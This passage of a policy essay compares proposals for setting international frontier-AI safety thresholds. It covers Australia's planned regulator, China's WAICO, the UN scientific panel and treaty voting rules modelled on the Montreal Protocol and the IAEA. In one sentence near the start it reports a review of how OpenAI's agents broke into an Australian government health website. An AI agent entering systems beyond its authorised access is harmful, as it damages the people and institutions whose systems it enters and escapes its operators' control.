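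Australia signed the September call and then announced its own regulator on 10 November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the plan. Companies offering frontier AI in Australia would have to:

- maintain security throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation;
- report incidents rapidly;
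- publish their safety frameworks;
- respond to updated standards.

The regulator could impose "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government has not yet said whether coverage would depend on computing power, capability, revenue or something else.

On the same day, the government released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government health website. Australia had suffered harm from a model that a foreign company built under foreign rules, so it understandably wants its own powers. Those powers may be hard to use against a developer with few staff or assets in the country, but Australia could still restrict sales there. A separate regulator also would not need a wholly separate threshold, because Australia could adopt a common measurement and choose its own limit.

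### China's position and the talks with Washington

China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, but it has also built its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country joined.

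The number of signatories later reached 38, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The Russian report describes WAICO's work as sharing technology, aligning national strategies and running joint research and education projects, none of which involves setting a safety limit. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed WAICO as mostly for show, with no clear commitments. The Business Times, however, argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without formal authority. For instance, if its members build their public services on Chinese models, they may come to use Chinese testing methods as standard.

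The United States and China also held a first discussion of AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit that month, they agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before a November trip to China that the two sides also aimed to share best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

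The modest step of sharing test methods could matter more than a joint statement about thresholds. If both countries used the same test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, each could see whether the other's limit was stricter. A deal between these two governments would still leave other countries in the same position as the outsiders of 1988. China has invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, so each power now has a forum it would prefer the other to join.

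### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed its 40 members from candidates across 140 countries, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members come from all five UN regions, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest.

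This gives the panel a broader mandate than any private commission has, but much weaker powers than the EU's scientific panel, which can at least send formal alerts to a regulator. The panel cannot set a threshold because the General Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. It also has no legal right to examine unreleased models. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in the first report because, according to Tanner and colleagues, they feared recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

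In September the panel published a brief on the risk of losing human control over AI. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General encouraged experts from AI laboratories to contribute to the panel's work. A national regulator could use such briefs by, for example, promising to explain publicly any conflict between its threshold and the panel's findings.

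Governments discuss the panel's work at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which all 193 member states can attend. The dialogue first met in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027, but it has no mandate to continue after that. Before the first meeting, governments ranked building countries' own AI capacity as the top priority, while most other groups put safety first. A universal body would therefore have to offer poorer countries more than a limit on models developed elsewhere.

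### Treaties that could move a threshold

Several researchers have proposed treaties with real power over AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose lowest thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. One of the strictest, by Miotti and Wasil, would regulate even training runs that used about 38,000 times less computation than training Llama 3.1 did. It would allow development above 10^24 FLOP only inside a single multinational institution.

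Under the proposed treaty, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Heim and Koessler, two researchers on compute policy, think the threshold might need revising every couple of months, so a yearly meeting could be too infrequent.

Scholefield and colleagues suggest a threshold above which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. States would consent by joining the treaty, but the institutes would decide about individual models. That is a heavy responsibility because, as the paper reports, Britain's institute says current tests cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty would also need to specify whether one institute could order a pause alone or several had to agree.

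In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a different division of work. An international organisation would certify whether each country regulated AI to an agreed standard, and national governments would regulate their own companies. Members could refuse to import products built with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. These restrictions would make the standard enforceable, but they would also put strong pressure on countries that had not agreed to it.

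Existing treaties show how voting might work. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and expert panels advise its members. If the members cannot reach consensus on tightening the limit for a chemical already covered, they can vote. A change needs two-thirds of the countries voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. Suppose that 90 developing countries and 30 others vote:

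votes in favour = 75 developing + 10 others = 85 of 120, or 71%

The change fails despite having more than two-thirds of the votes, because only 10 of the 30 other countries support it. A change that passes binds every member, including those that voted against it, about six months after official notice. Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

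An AI treaty could use a similar rule, with one group for countries that host frontier developers and another for the rest. But if only the United States and China belonged to the first group, a majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto. Admitting countries with smaller developers, such as France and Canada, would remove the vetoes, but the United States and China might then have no reason to sign.

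Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution proposed in the September statement to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's 35-member board combines expertise with wider representation. The outgoing board designates 13 members, chiefly countries advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. Most decisions need a simple majority, so no country has a veto. However, the agency's safety standards do not generally bind its members, which still make the final decisions about their own reactors.

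### Slow bodies and rival bodies

Good evidence supports the complaint that broad international bodies are too slow. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 27 governments and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to work together on identifying thresholds for unacceptable AI risk. More than two years later, the September and November statements contained no shared number. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with heavy fines or prison for executives.

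Group size is not the only cause of delay. The Basel Committee had few members, yet it took 14 years to produce its ratio and then gave banks more than four years to comply. Countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol about two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, and tightened its limits in 1990. The danger was measurable, and ozone-depleting chemicals had fairly few producers, some of which were developing substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but governments do not agree on how to measure the danger, and no developer has a harmless substitute to sell.

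A national body could act sooner, and if it were American, its limit would cover most of today's leading developers. But other countries might ignore the limit or treat it as a tool of American policy. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that some firms were already turning to Chinese models, or combining them with American ones, where American models were less available or too expensive. A strict US threshold could speed up this shift, and foreign governments would have little reason to trust a lenient one.

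Rival institutions have also appeared, although WAICO was not a response to any American threshold. Several participants worried that WAICO and Pax Silica would divide AI governance into two camps. The division is not complete, since Kazakhstan, which signed the September call, belongs to both organisations. It presumably sees no reason to choose between them while neither tells it which models it may use, but a binding threshold from one side could force it to choose.

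The United States could begin with a national limit and commit in advance to sharing control of it. The charter of the body that sets the limit might give foreign regulators votes from a fixed date, starting with those that had adopted its tests. It might also let foreign regulators see the evidence before that date. Without a date, the founders would have little reason to give up control while the arrangement suited them. The Basel Committee admitted China and India 21 years after it set its capital ratio, when a crisis in its founders' own banks had made the old membership hard to defend.
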